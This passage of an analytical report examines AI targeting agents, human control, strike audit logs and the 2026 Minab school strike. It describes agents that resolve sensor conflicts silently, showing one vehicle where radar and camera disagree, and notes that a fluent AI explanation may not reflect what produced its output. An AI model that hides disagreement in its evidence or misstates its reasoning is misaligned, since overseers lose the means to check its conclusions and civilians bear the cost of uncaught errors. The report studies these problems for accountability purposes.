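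The same features take work away from the people who are supposed to exercise judgement. In one of Davidovic's examples, radar puts a vehicle's speed at 45 miles an hour and a camera puts it at 38. The agent attributes the gap to differences in delay and viewing angle, and shows one vehicle instead of two. Usually this will be correct and save an analyst some trouble. But if there were two vehicles, and one was a baker's van, the officer would see a single track and no sign that the sensors had disagreed.

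Suppose a commander asks an agent to find the drone workshops in a district. The agent treats the lorries as significant and the flour deliveries as irrelevant, gives a recent phone call more weight than the old file, sends a drone to photograph the loading bay, and shows an officer one building. Even an officer with ten minutes, full authority and good training is left to approve or reject a conclusion, because the agent chose the evidence, resolved the conflicts in it and defined the alternatives. Davidovic argues that human judgement has too little effect in the parts of the process where such agents operate, and that using them there is incompatible with international proposals for human judgement and control. She limits this claim to a subset of agents, mainly those that merge data or manage a battle in lethal operations, and considers a ban on them unrealistic.

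Commanders have always relied on other people's interpretations. Intelligence staff do most of the work on a target before a commander hears of it, yet few people conclude that the commander's approval is empty. If Davidovic's argument is that any earlier interpretation defeats the commander's judgement, it applies to these approvals too. But a commander can summon an analyst, ask what they left out and hold them responsible for the answer. An agent can also produce an explanation on request, though a fluent explanation may not describe what actually led to the output. An inspector could therefore check whether the officer was able to see which evidence the agent had discarded, and to reopen the question with it.

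It is unclear how far armed forces have gone in this direction. Davidovic knows of no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management platform from the American company Anduril, is built around a language-model agent. But she quotes the Pentagon's promise, in its AI strategy of January 2026, to develop agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

### The hearing of 16 September 2026

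The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI and human rights on 16 September 2026. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has shaped, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

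Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch have both rejected human approval as a sufficient safeguard. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), which went into the hearing record, calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the kill chain. According to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026), the more than 200 groups and individuals who backed the statement warned that a "human in the loop" may end up "rubber-stamping" killing at greater speed and scale. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in June, calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting. Feldstein's complaint that reviewers have very little time is narrower, and a military could in principle meet it by adding reviewers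 or cutting the number of targets.

None of the five represented the Pentagon. Congress had heard its side in May, when Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee that the Maven team builds tools that "amplify human judgment". As evidence from Epic Fury, he cited a fourfold rise in users, an eightfold rise in daily data use, and a reduction in the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. These figures measure how much people used the system and how fast they worked with it. Supporting the claim about judgement would require other figures, such as how many nominations reviewers refused and how many of those refusals were right.

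The military scholar Paul Lushenko told Small Wars Journal that Maven has been a strong asset, but that there must be guidelines on its use and on who is accountable for misuse. He expects them to come from a combination of civilian overseers, military culture and technical limits.

### The case for trained staff, doctrine and legal review

Defenders of the present system argue that the time a commander spends on final approval is only part of the human review. In US doctrine, that approval comes after vetting, validation and legal advice, each of which gives somebody a chance to stop the strike. A commander who spends 30 seconds on a building that analysts have studied for a month is relying on their work, much as a surgeon relies on a scan that a radiologist has read. This argument is persuasive for deliberate targets, provided that the earlier checks took place, were recent and did not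 all depend on the same database entry. It is weaker for a target that appeared an hour ago, because the 30 seconds may be a large part of all the human attention that target gets.

According to the defence in Small Wars Journal, human judgement has already shaped the mission before anyone clicks "approve", because commanders set the geographic boundaries, the rules of engagement, the characteristics of a target, the confidence threshold and the procedures for calling off an attack. On this view, another click at the last second may add nothing. This is often true when the operator is tired and has no time to check. Limits set in advance work best where the commander can foresee what the force will meet, as with warships in an empty stretch of sea. In a town, an order to attack only drone workshops does not help anyone tell a workshop from a tractor-repair shop, so someone still has to verify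 each building.

Wood and Rebera defend the people in the system more than its procedures. They accept that a human in the loop may not understand the software, follow every step or react fast enough, but they argue that practical judgement can make up for some of this, even when nobody can explain the software's output. Officers develop this judgement through training, experience and good character. In one example, a system flags an unarmed person as a threat, but someone reviews the video, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. Judgement may also matter when the software is correct. An enemy soldier washing in a river is a lawful target, yet a person may see a reason not to shoot that no designer thought to include.

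In the example of the unarmed person, the reviewer had the video, the time to watch it and the power to do nothing. Good character would not have helped a reviewer who saw only a red symbol and a countdown. Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as something people can use up. A force that accepts this would limit how many nominations one person may approve in a shift and keep its most rested reviewers for buildings in towns. The duty roster would record these limits, so an inspector could check whether commanders kept to them on the busiest day of the campaign.

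## What records must show to reconstruct a strike

An inspector can check review times and refusals only if the force recorded them. Armed forces count better records among the gains from AI, and these records could help their critics as much as the forces themselves. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter that the Pentagon's Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies published in May 2026, applies the usual worry about opaque algorithms to people. Under stress, people have always made decisions that nobody could fully reconstruct, because they acted on partial information, in fear and haste, and later relied on memory. Software, by contrast, can record what information the staff considered and which options they rejected.

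Suppose an officer in 2003 approved a strike on a workshop after a phone call and a look at a printed photograph. A year later, an investigator would find a signature and perhaps four people who remembered the call differently. If the staff had worked in a system like Maven, the investigator might find the photograph, its date, the rejected options and the minute each person opened the file.

Filler defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output. He distinguishes it from accountability, arguing that an audit trail excuses nobody but provides the evidence for holding a commander to account. He gives no example of a strike that was explained using such a record. How much a real log would help explain a strike depends on what the force chose to record and who may read it.

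### What to record

An audit trail is a time-stamped record of the data, outputs, warnings and human actions that led to a decision. In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, Khachatryan wants it to cover every input and decision, the options that staff considered or rejected, and how they weighed military advantage against harm to civilians. An investigator would need at least the following.

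| Item in the record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Source and age of each piece of data | Was the evidence current, and did it come from more than one place? |
| Software and model version, with settings | Which other targets might have the same fault? |
| Outputs and confidence scores | What did the staff have in front of them? |
| Alternatives | Could they have chosen something safer? |
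| Warnings, and who dismissed them | Did anyone have a reason to doubt the target? |
| Name of the person who approved each step | Who has to explain it? |
| Time each person spent on the file | Was a real check possible? |
| Damage assessment and later reports of harm | Did the force notice its mistake? |

The settings include the confidence threshold and the rule for linking a lorry to a phone call, both of which somebody chose. Khachatryan, an international lawyer, also proposes adding a "responsibility matrix" to the log, which would link each stage of a system's life, from data collection to the review after a strike, to a named person or team. An investigator could then trace the label on the workshop back to whoever approved the model's training pictures, even years later.

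Both authors want logs that resist tampering. In one common method, software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each entry together with the code of the entry before it. If someone later edits the fourth of ten entries, its code changes, and so do the codes of the six that follow. Anyone outside the unit who kept a copy of the last code can detect the edit. The method cannot reveal that someone originally entered false information or left something out.

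### Ten entries for one building

An invented log of the strike on the workshop might look like this.

| Entry | Time | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 14:05 | A drone photographs four lorries and a stack of long crates at the building. |
| 2 | 14:40 | Software translates an intercepted call from nearby and links it to the photograph. |
| 3 | 14:42 | Model version 4.2 labels the building "drone assembly" with a score of 71, above the threshold of 60. "Vehicle repair" scores 24. |
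| 4 | 14:42 | Warning: the label conflicts with the database entry "tractor repair", last checked in 2011. |
| 5 | 15:10 | Analyst A opens the photograph for 40 seconds, dismisses the warning without giving a reason and nominates the building. |
| 6 | 17:30 | Lawyer B spends 4 minutes on the file, notes that bakers work there from 03:00 to noon, and advises striking in the afternoon. |
| 7 | 19:05 | The software lists three options: strike at 05:30, strike at 15:00, or take another photograph first. Planner C picks 05:30 after 2 minutes. |
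| 8 | 21:40 | Commander D approves a list of 45 targets after 6 minutes, without opening this file. |
| 9 | Tuesday 05:30 | A bomb lands 2 metres from its aim point at the western end. |
| 10 | 09:15 | Assessor E, using one drone image, records the workshop as destroyed and sees no civilian harm. |

A strike kills two people, both bakers, and the building turns out to have been a tractor-repair shop. Before interviewing anyone, the investigator can establish from the records that the bomb landed where the crew aimed it, that the case for the strike rested on one photograph and one phone call, and that an analyst dismissed a warning that contradicted that case.

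The times also show that the staff had no need to hurry. The impact came 15 hours and 25 minutes after the photograph. A, B and C together spent 6 minutes and 40 seconds on the building, less than 1 per cent of that time, and D spent an average of 8 seconds on each target on the list. The staff could have photographed the building again on Tuesday and decided on Wednesday. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for checking cannot cite lack of time as an excuse for failing to take precautions. Without recorded times, an investigator would struggle to show that a force had deliberately shortened its checks.

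Entry 7, which records the rejected options, may be the most damaging. The law requires feasible precautions, and the staff had two on the screen: striking after the bakers had gone home, and taking another photograph, which might have shown tractors. If the log had omitted these options, the staff could have said they had no others.

Entry 10 is wrong about civilian harm, probably because one image from above did not show the bodies under the roof. If the force closes the log at 09:15, its statistics will count the strike as a success that harmed no civilians. Someone has to be able to add the families' report when it arrives a week later.

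The investigator cannot tell why Analyst A cleared the warning. Analyst A may have thought a 15-year-old entry worthless, may have phoned a colleague who knew the town, or may have been clearing warnings without reading them. The log has no entry for vetting, so either nobody did it or somebody did it in another system. Commander D may have discussed the building at a briefing that nobody logged. The investigator also cannot tell who set the threshold at 60 or who wanted 45 targets that night.

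An hour and a half after the lawyer advised an afternoon strike, planner C chose to strike at 05:30. The records don't show whether C's screen displayed that advice, and this missing information could change the finding about C. If the screen displayed it, C disregarded a lawyer's advice on how to spare civilians. If it didn't, C may have chosen reasonably from the information available, and the fault lies with whoever designed the screen.

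Removing a field from the log can distort the finding just as badly. Without entry 4, analyst A would seem to have accepted a label well above the threshold, supported by a phone call, and been unlucky. If the log kept the warning but dropped the words "last checked in 2011", A would seem to have overridden a current official record. The full entry supports the fairer judgement that A had good reason to distrust the old record and equally good reason to check it. Keeping doubts outside the system also distorts the finding, as with the analyst's note that reportedly went unseen before the Minab school strike.

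### Why a log is not an explanation

Entry 3 contains a score of 71 but no reason for it. The model may have responded to the crates, the lorries or a shadow that looked like a wing. An article in Just Security on investigating military AI points out that users of a machine-learning system can see its inputs and outputs, but not necessarily how it got from one to the other.

An investigator can test whether the crates affected the model's score, but only if the force kept the photograph and version 4.2 of the model. A technician can run the model on the original photograph, then again with the crates blotted out. If the score falls from 71 to 30, the crates probably mattered, though the blot itself might have caused the fall. The military ethicist Joe Chapa told the congressional hearing in September that small changes in the input can produce substantially different outputs, according to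 Oliverio. Chapa added that with more complex systems it can be difficult to reconstruct how a particular recommendation came about.

The entries about people explain just as little. They show that Analyst A had the photograph open for 40 seconds, but not whether A studied it. Anna Mysyshyn, who researches AI governance in Ukraine, told the same hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has identified uncertainties and biases in decision support tools, in their users and in the interaction between the two. A log of outputs and clicks is least informative about the interaction. For example, it cannot show whether A saw drone crates in the picture because the words "drone assembly" were already on the screen.

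A force could require everyone who dismisses a warning to write a sentence explaining why. An investigator would learn far more from "The entry is 15 years old and the crates match those at two known workshops" than from the 40 seconds. But written reasons can become routine, especially if staff pick them from a menu or a language model drafts them, so the log should record who or what wrote the text.

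Investigators will still have to interview people, but with a log they can ask A about a particular warning at 15:10 and compare the answer with the other entries. No witness can misstate the order of events without being noticed. In this respect, Filler is right that a decision made through software can leave better evidence than one made over the phone.

### What the law requires forces to keep

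The law of war obliges states to repress grave breaches and suppress other violations, which they can hardly do without investigating. But as Just Security notes, the law does not prescribe how to investigate or what types of evidence to collect, and each state decides how much evidence is sufficient. The law therefore has no explicit rule requiring a force to log warnings or keep old versions of a model.

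Geneva Academy's *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of IHL* (international humanitarian law, or the law of war) is the result of a five-year project that the ICRC joined. It contains 16 guidelines, and its advice starts with how to record information. The ICRC also recommends that states use "all feasible means" to collect and preserve evidence.

A text log is feasible because it needs little storage. If each entry is two kilobytes, about a page of plain text, ten entries for each of the 13,000 targets in Epic Fury would fill 260 megabytes. Logging nine rejected nominations per target in the same way would bring the total to 2.6 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Images, recordings and old models need much more space, but the force already had to store them to use them, so keeping them is mainly a matter of not deleting them.

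Investigators need these records to tell an accident from a breach, because the finding often depends on what people knew, or had reason to know, before the strike. Just Security reports that critics have often accused states of being too quick to conclude that a harmful incident was an accident. The dismissed warning in entry 4 would make that conclusion harder to defend.

Just Security also expects that harm involving AI will result more often from collective failures, such as poor training or insufficient testing, than from one person's misconduct. Such failures are seldom visible in a single log but can be found by comparing hundreds. An investigator could search for every building that version 4.2 had labelled "drone assembly" despite a conflicting older entry, a search that could take months with paper files. If staff had dismissed 190 of 200 warnings about these conflicts, the inquiry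 should turn from analyst A to the people who trained the analysts and designed the warnings.

### Military records in court

Lawyers use the term "battlefield evidence" for material that armed forces obtain in their operations and that is later used in criminal proceedings. *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare* (Wells, 2025) traces its use to the Nuremberg trials, where prosecutors relied on hundreds of tons of captured German documents. At the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, American aerial images showed the movement of men and vehicles around Srebrenica.

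A recent Ukrainian case shows what a drone recording can contribute to an investigation. In June 2022, a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone filmed Russian forces firing on a civilian couple's car near Izium. Soldiers then picked up the wounded husband and threw him into a ditch. The military gave the footage to the police, who began investigating after Ukraine recaptured the town. They interviewed the victims and witnesses, examined the site and collected shell casings. They also found intercepted calls in which a Russian soldier described the same events to his wife and a friend and said he had killed a man. With further information from a prisoner of war, they identified the speaker as Klim Kerzhaev, the commander of a motorised rifle company. A Ukrainian court convicted him in his absence of attempted murder and cruel treatment of civilians, and sentenced him to 15 years.

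The video showed what had happened, but the police needed the calls and the prisoner to find out who was responsible. A strike log would make this easier because it contains names. It would also avoid some common weaknesses of battlefield evidence. Soldiers may have only five or ten minutes at a site, so they often fail to record exactly where they found an item or who collected it, and they leave gaps in the chain of custody, the record of everyone who has held it. Software can log such details automatically.

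However, in the prosecutions that Wells describes, armed forces supplied evidence about others, usually enemies or terrorists, and did so when it suited their governments. NATO countries withheld evidence against Slobodan Milošević while they thought he might help to make peace, and handed it over after deciding that he was an obstacle to it. A force has even less reason to volunteer a log that could convict its own officers.

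A court would also have to decide whether to trust the log. For the strike on the workshop, the court might need one expert on the drone, another on the translation software, and others on the model and the linking rule. Wells thinks having each expert explain one system could be enough, but nobody has tested this in practice. Judges might reject the evidence because it is unfamiliar, or trust it too much because it came from a computer.

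The accused also has an interest in the records. Prosecutors must generally disclose evidence in their possession that favours the defence, and planner C would want to know what the screen displayed. If the government withheld that record as a state secret, the court might have to either hold an unfair trial or not try C at all.

### Who gets to read the log

Armed forces classify almost everything they collect, and Wells finds that they usually have no legal duty to share it with police or prosecutors. Governments normally do not pass on another country's intelligence without its permission. If an ally's drone took the photograph in entry 1, that ally could keep the main evidence for the strike out of an inquiry.

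Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who learned about entry 2 would stop using that phone. Wells expects AI to make officials even more cautious, because when nobody can tell which item influenced a complex system's output, every item may seem worth protecting. Officials also worry about hacking, such as the 2023 breach of the International Criminal Court's systems. Yet the secret parts of the invented log are mostly in the first three entries. A force could withhold the photograph and the call and still disclose that an analyst had dismissed a warning and that the commander had not opened the file.

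Records also have to last until someone knows to ask for them. According to Shabibi, the public learned only in 2026, from Manson's book, that Maven had played a part in the 2019 strike at Barisha. When NPR sued for the military's assessment, it had little way of knowing to request the software's detections. Wells describes another case, in which forensic scientists took nearly a decade to match fingerprints on bombs planted in Iraq in 2007 to Anis Sardar, whom a British jury then convicted of murder. If a force deletes its logs and old models after two or three years, investigators cannot reopen cases like these.

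Officials may also say that the records do not exist, or that they cannot search them. A spokesperson told reporters that the US military had no way of knowing whether it had used AI in particular strikes. But Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that hundreds of people work in the Maven Smart System at once, using shared resources and common workflows. Software that coordinates so many people normally has to track who did what. Either Maven does not keep those records in a form that staff can match to strikes, or the spokesperson was wrong. A legislator could ask which is true, and whether the unit under investigation, a central office or Palantir holds the only copy. For now, outsiders often depend on journalists. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), which examines new proposals in Congress, notes that the Wall Street Journal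 reported the military's use of the chatbot Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Unless legislators make disclosure compulsory, officials will mostly decide what to release.

### Whether logs push blame onto the last operator

Better records could also make accountability less fair. The invented log times analyst A's look at the photograph to the second, but omits the officer who wanted 45 targets that night, the office that left a database entry unchecked for 15 years, and the developer who trained the model. Anyone who reads only the log will blame A. Filler himself warns of "moral car washing", in which senior leaders claim they lacked knowledge, control or access to the evidence, so that their subordinates are held accountable instead.

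His answer is to record the decisions of senior people and developers too. The records should identify who accepted each risk, made each design compromise and took each operational shortcut. Filler would hold developers responsible for foreseeable design flaws, operators for judging the situation in front of them, commanders for authorising the system's use, and states for the rules that govern it. Khachatryan's responsibility matrix would put many of those names in the log. In the workshop case, the log would also need entries made weeks or months before the strike, showing who set the threshold, which tests version 4.2 had passed and which order fixed the number of targets.

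Fuller logs are a good answer in principle, but the people who decide what to record may be the ones whom fuller entries would expose. An investigator should therefore be suspicious of a log that describes analysts' actions in detail but has no entries about their superiors. The superiors' orders may still exist in emails and meeting notes, which the investigator should request along with the log.

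Getting rid of the log would not protect analyst A. The commander could still say that an analyst had nominated the wrong building, and A would have no evidence to offer in response. With a full log, A might be able to show that the system had issued 300 warnings during the shift, that nearly all of the previous month's warnings had been false, and that a superior had twice refused a request for more time.

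## What went wrong in the Minab school strike

A real strike seems to have gone wrong in much the same way as the invented workshop example. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of Operation Epic Fury, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to the preliminary findings of a US military inquiry, American forces fired on the building because an old record still listed it as a military site.

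More than nine months later, the Pentagon had not published the results of that inquiry. Satellite images and videos show the building and what happened to it, but almost all public information about what happened inside the US targeting process comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### A school beside a naval base

Satellite images in Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) show that in October 2013 the school building stood inside a walled compound belonging to the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's second military force. A representative of Iranian teachers' unions told Amnesty that the building had once been the compound's command headquarters. By October 2016, new walls separated the building from the base, two guard posts were gone, and the site had three gated entrances of its own.

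The change had been visible from above for years. The New York Times (2026) found a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls painted blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that a play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. Nobody has publicly established when lessons began, but public sources showed that the school existed. It had a website, and Reuters found it in a list of Iranian businesses.

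The naval base next to the school was a military objective that housed a missile brigade responsible for coastal defence. Amnesty criticises Iran for putting a school there, because the law of war also requires a government to keep civilians away from military objectives where feasible. Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base, although walls had separated the two for about ten years. The school's location did not make it a lawful target, but it did make an outdated label identifying the school as a naval building easier to believe.

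### A note in the wrong tool

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, runs the authoritative target database from which US forces build their strike lists. Every site in it has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that either the DIA or CENTCOM's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the school's entry. An investigator would want to know which office was responsible, and whether each thought the other was.

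In 2019 an analyst noticed that the supposed naval facility seemed to have become a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The analyst recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that nobody had linked to the authoritative database. Other staff reviewed the site several times in later years, but the database entry stayed the same. A US official similarly told AP that an analyst had identified the school about seven years before the strike and that the people developing targets did not know. The note is therefore among the better supported parts of the story, though both accounts rely on unnamed officials. Senators have since repeated it in letters to the Pentagon, but they cited press reports, so the letters do not confirm it.

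The database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its content by hand. A more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. Officials also told the Times that the DIA had paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy, so updating the entry for a small coastal base was probably not a priority.

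Old imagery, which reports often blame as well, cannot be the whole explanation. According to The Decoder, the Times found that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the walls had stood for around three years and the play area had been visible for two, so even the old images should have shown that the site had changed. The analyst also noticed the change in 2019. A newer image would have helped, but so would comparing the one on file with an image from 2013 or with the label.

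It is unclear how the US military had labelled the building. The Los Angeles Times described a naval facility, Bloomberg described an IRGC facility, and one person told the Post that the military had identified the building as a factory. Another person knew of an arms depot in the area but could not say whether it was the intended target. If the building was labelled a factory, somebody had probably looked at it after it stopped being a headquarters and reclassified it wrongly, which would be a worse mistake than leaving an old entry unchanged. The entry's change history would show which happened, but the Pentagon has not released it.

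### Warnings before the first strikes

The planners reportedly had one more chance to catch the error. CNN reported on 7 July that senior commanders bypassed warnings in databases that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and approved the strikes. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relates that three sources told CNN of repeated warnings to verify the information again. In CNN's follow-up report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen writes that two of them said commanders ignored these warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

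These accounts do not make clear whether a warning was attached to the school's own entry or covered the target list in general. The difference matters for judging the commanders. A warning about one building, like the one analyst A dismissed in the invented log, is a reason to check that building. If thousands of entries carried the same warning, a commander might have begun to ignore it, and whoever designed the warning would share the blame.

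Lack of time is a weak excuse either way. If rechecking a target took an analyst two hours, 50 analysts could have rechecked all of the first day's 1,000 targets in a working week. The campaign followed weeks of planning, and the Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites to strike. The school was also a fixed building, so staff could have dropped it from the first day's list and lost very little, even if it had been the naval facility they thought it was.

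It is also unknown how carefully anyone checked the list. The Decoder reports that US doctrine makes target vetting, the check on the intelligence behind a target, optional. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Yet three people familiar with the process told the Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting, given the speed and scale of the operation. Planners had added hundreds of locations in the final weeks, and each also needed an analyst's attention.

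The no-strike list should have protected the school even if the school's target entry was wrong. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told AP that the list was well known to be out of date and that staff cuts had stopped work to update it.

A former senior defence official told the Post that a three-star commander usually approves strikes. The Pentagon has not said who approved this one.

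### The morning of 28 February

The strike happened on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on the country at about 9.45 local time. School staff started telephoning parents around 10, and state media announced the closure of all schools at 10.15. AP describes a man who collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two relatives, aged six and seven. They said their own father was on his way, and ten minutes later the man heard the explosions.

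Witnesses and officials disagree about when the school was hit. The provincial governor said 10.45. According to Airwars (2026), a wounded teacher put the first hit at around 11.16. A father who lost two sons told the Post that he had reached the school at about 11.20 and was waiting outside when the attack began. A satellite image from 10.23 shows the building intact, which fits either time. If the later time is right, US forces had been bombing Iran for an hour and a half when they hit the school.

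The number of missiles is also in dispute. Several survivors described two, less than a minute apart, and a UN fact-finding mission later found that two cruise missiles had hit the school. Iran's education ministry said there were three strikes. A Red Crescent doctor said that the second missile hit a prayer room where staff had taken children for shelter after the first.

A verified video shows a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires from ships and submarines, striking the base next to the school. The preliminary US inquiry found that a Tomahawk hit the school too. Amnesty was more cautious in March, noting that the missile in the video did not strike the school and that it could not verify where the Tomahawk parts shown on Iranian state television had come from. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks, and Israel denies any part in the strike.

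US forces probably aimed at the school building itself rather than missing a target next door. The school stood about 74 metres from the nearest building they hit in the compound, and several people told the Post that the school was on the US target list. Planners who believed the building belonged to the navy also had no reason to avoid school hours, so the wrong label affected the timing of the strike as well as the choice of target.

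### How many people died

The counts differ widely, partly because newspapers and politicians kept repeating early Iranian figures after Iranian officials had lowered them.

| Who counted | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, early March | 168 | at least 110 |
| Iranian state media, as reported by CNN | 182 | 168 |
| Prosecutor of Minab county, 9 April | 156 | 120 pupils |
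| US senators, July, citing press reports | at least 175 | about 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars, updated 8 October | at least 157 | 123 |

Airwars's count of 157 is the most useful minimum because it names every person and Airwars checked Iran's official list against other sources. Its upper estimate was 168 when AP reported it. The UN mission's figures match exactly, but the mission may have used the same list, so the match may not be independent confirmation. The prosecutor's total includes a six-month-old foetus. CNN's figure of 168 children probably comes from mistaking the early total for the number of children.

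The Iranian government has used the dead for propaganda, and Amnesty reports that it forced some families to take part in a state funeral. That is a reason to distrust its death toll, although its own prosecutor reduced the figure. AP reports that doctors at the local hospital estimated at least 108 bodies by the end of the first day and warned that this was likely an undercount. Many of the dead could be identified only by DNA tests, a sock or a ring.

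### The dispute over AI's part

Within two weeks, members of Congress asked whether AI had helped select the school. CENTCOM declined to comment because of the inquiry. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor report published on 18 March, cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign who blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. They said the compound had probably been on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed the changes in the images, missed public information about the school, or failed to enter it in the database. Officials also told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

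History partly supports them, because forces can make this mistake without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress afterwards that database maintenance had "suffered in recent years" because his workforce was spread thin.

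Bloomberg's September account of the unreleased inquiry, based on officials involved in the investigation, gives AI a larger part. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises the chain of failures they described: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that military records still labelled the site an IRGC facility, and that the Maven Smart System included it among the targets it recommended for the first day. The article also reports that some CENTCOM personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the software had cut work on the list of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

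These accounts are largely compatible. Semafor's sources were explaining where the error came from, while Bloomberg's were explaining why it wasn't caught. Nobody has produced evidence that software misidentified the school as a naval base, and Bloomberg's sources did not say that software ordered the strike. It is quite possible that people entered the wrong label and failed to correct it, that Maven then presented the building as a recommended target with coordinates and a priority, and that staff mistook the old error for a new finding that somebody had checked.

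Bloomberg's account of how the staff behaved deserves more weight than Semafor's because Bloomberg's sources had taken part in the inquiry. Semafor published 18 days after the strike, before the investigators had finished. Bloomberg's sources may still have had their own reasons for talking, such as shifting blame from a command to the software or from the software to the analysts. Without the investigators' report, nobody outside the government can tell how much importance they gave to each failure.

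Semafor's sources also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than people and even an internet search might have revealed the school. That is a good argument about what AI could have done, but CENTCOM was using Maven, and it did not prevent the strike. According to Albergotti, reviewers who notice something odd can request a computer-vision comparison of images from different dates. Nobody has said whether they did so in this case. The weakness of this arrangement is that someone must already be suspicious before the software checks the images.

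It is unclear whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The building had apparently been on file for years, so planners using paper lists could have chosen it. But if CSIS is right that the first day's 1,000 targets were ten times what US forces could have managed before, planners without Maven would have picked about 100, and a building at the edge of a coastal base might not have been among them. The tenfold figure is doubtful, however, and President Trump had made Iran's navy a priority, so the building might have been chosen anyway.

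On 23 October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that AI had helped with the targeting and that a person had made the decision. Few people dispute this. It would be more useful to know how old the label was, whether the person's screen showed any warning, and how long they spent reviewing the building, but all of this is still unknown.

### An inquiry without a published report

The US military knew early that it was probably responsible. Within a week of the strike, it had completed the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, which cover basic questions such as whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target. These stages indicated that US forces had hit the school, according to Cohen. Trump said on 7 March that Iran was responsible. On 10 March, a White House spokesperson said that the Pentagon would release a full report.

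An unnamed general from outside CENTCOM led the formal inquiry and submitted an initial report to CENTCOM in April. On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). He also testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, the closest any senior official has come to publicly accepting responsibility. On 24 June Trump said, "I don't think it was us" (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters, 2026).

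Cohen's sources also said that nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all relevant images and other intelligence. By early July it had not begun. The sources called this unprecedented for a strike this important and said that leaders at the Pentagon and CENTCOM were worried about embarrassment. A year earlier, a DIA review had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job.

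A US official told CNN that the independent inquiry replaced the third stage because the investigators had to be separate from any agency with a role in the strike. That is a reasonable argument for not letting the DIA judge its own work, but a less convincing one for doing without the DIA's evidence, which the investigators could have checked. The official blamed the delay since April on having to examine failures that went back years and involved many layers.

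CENTCOM also gave only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews, according to Cohen's sources. This may have done more immediate harm than the delay in publication. US forces were still bombing Iran in July, and the commanders choosing targets could have used what witnesses said about stale records and bypassed warnings.

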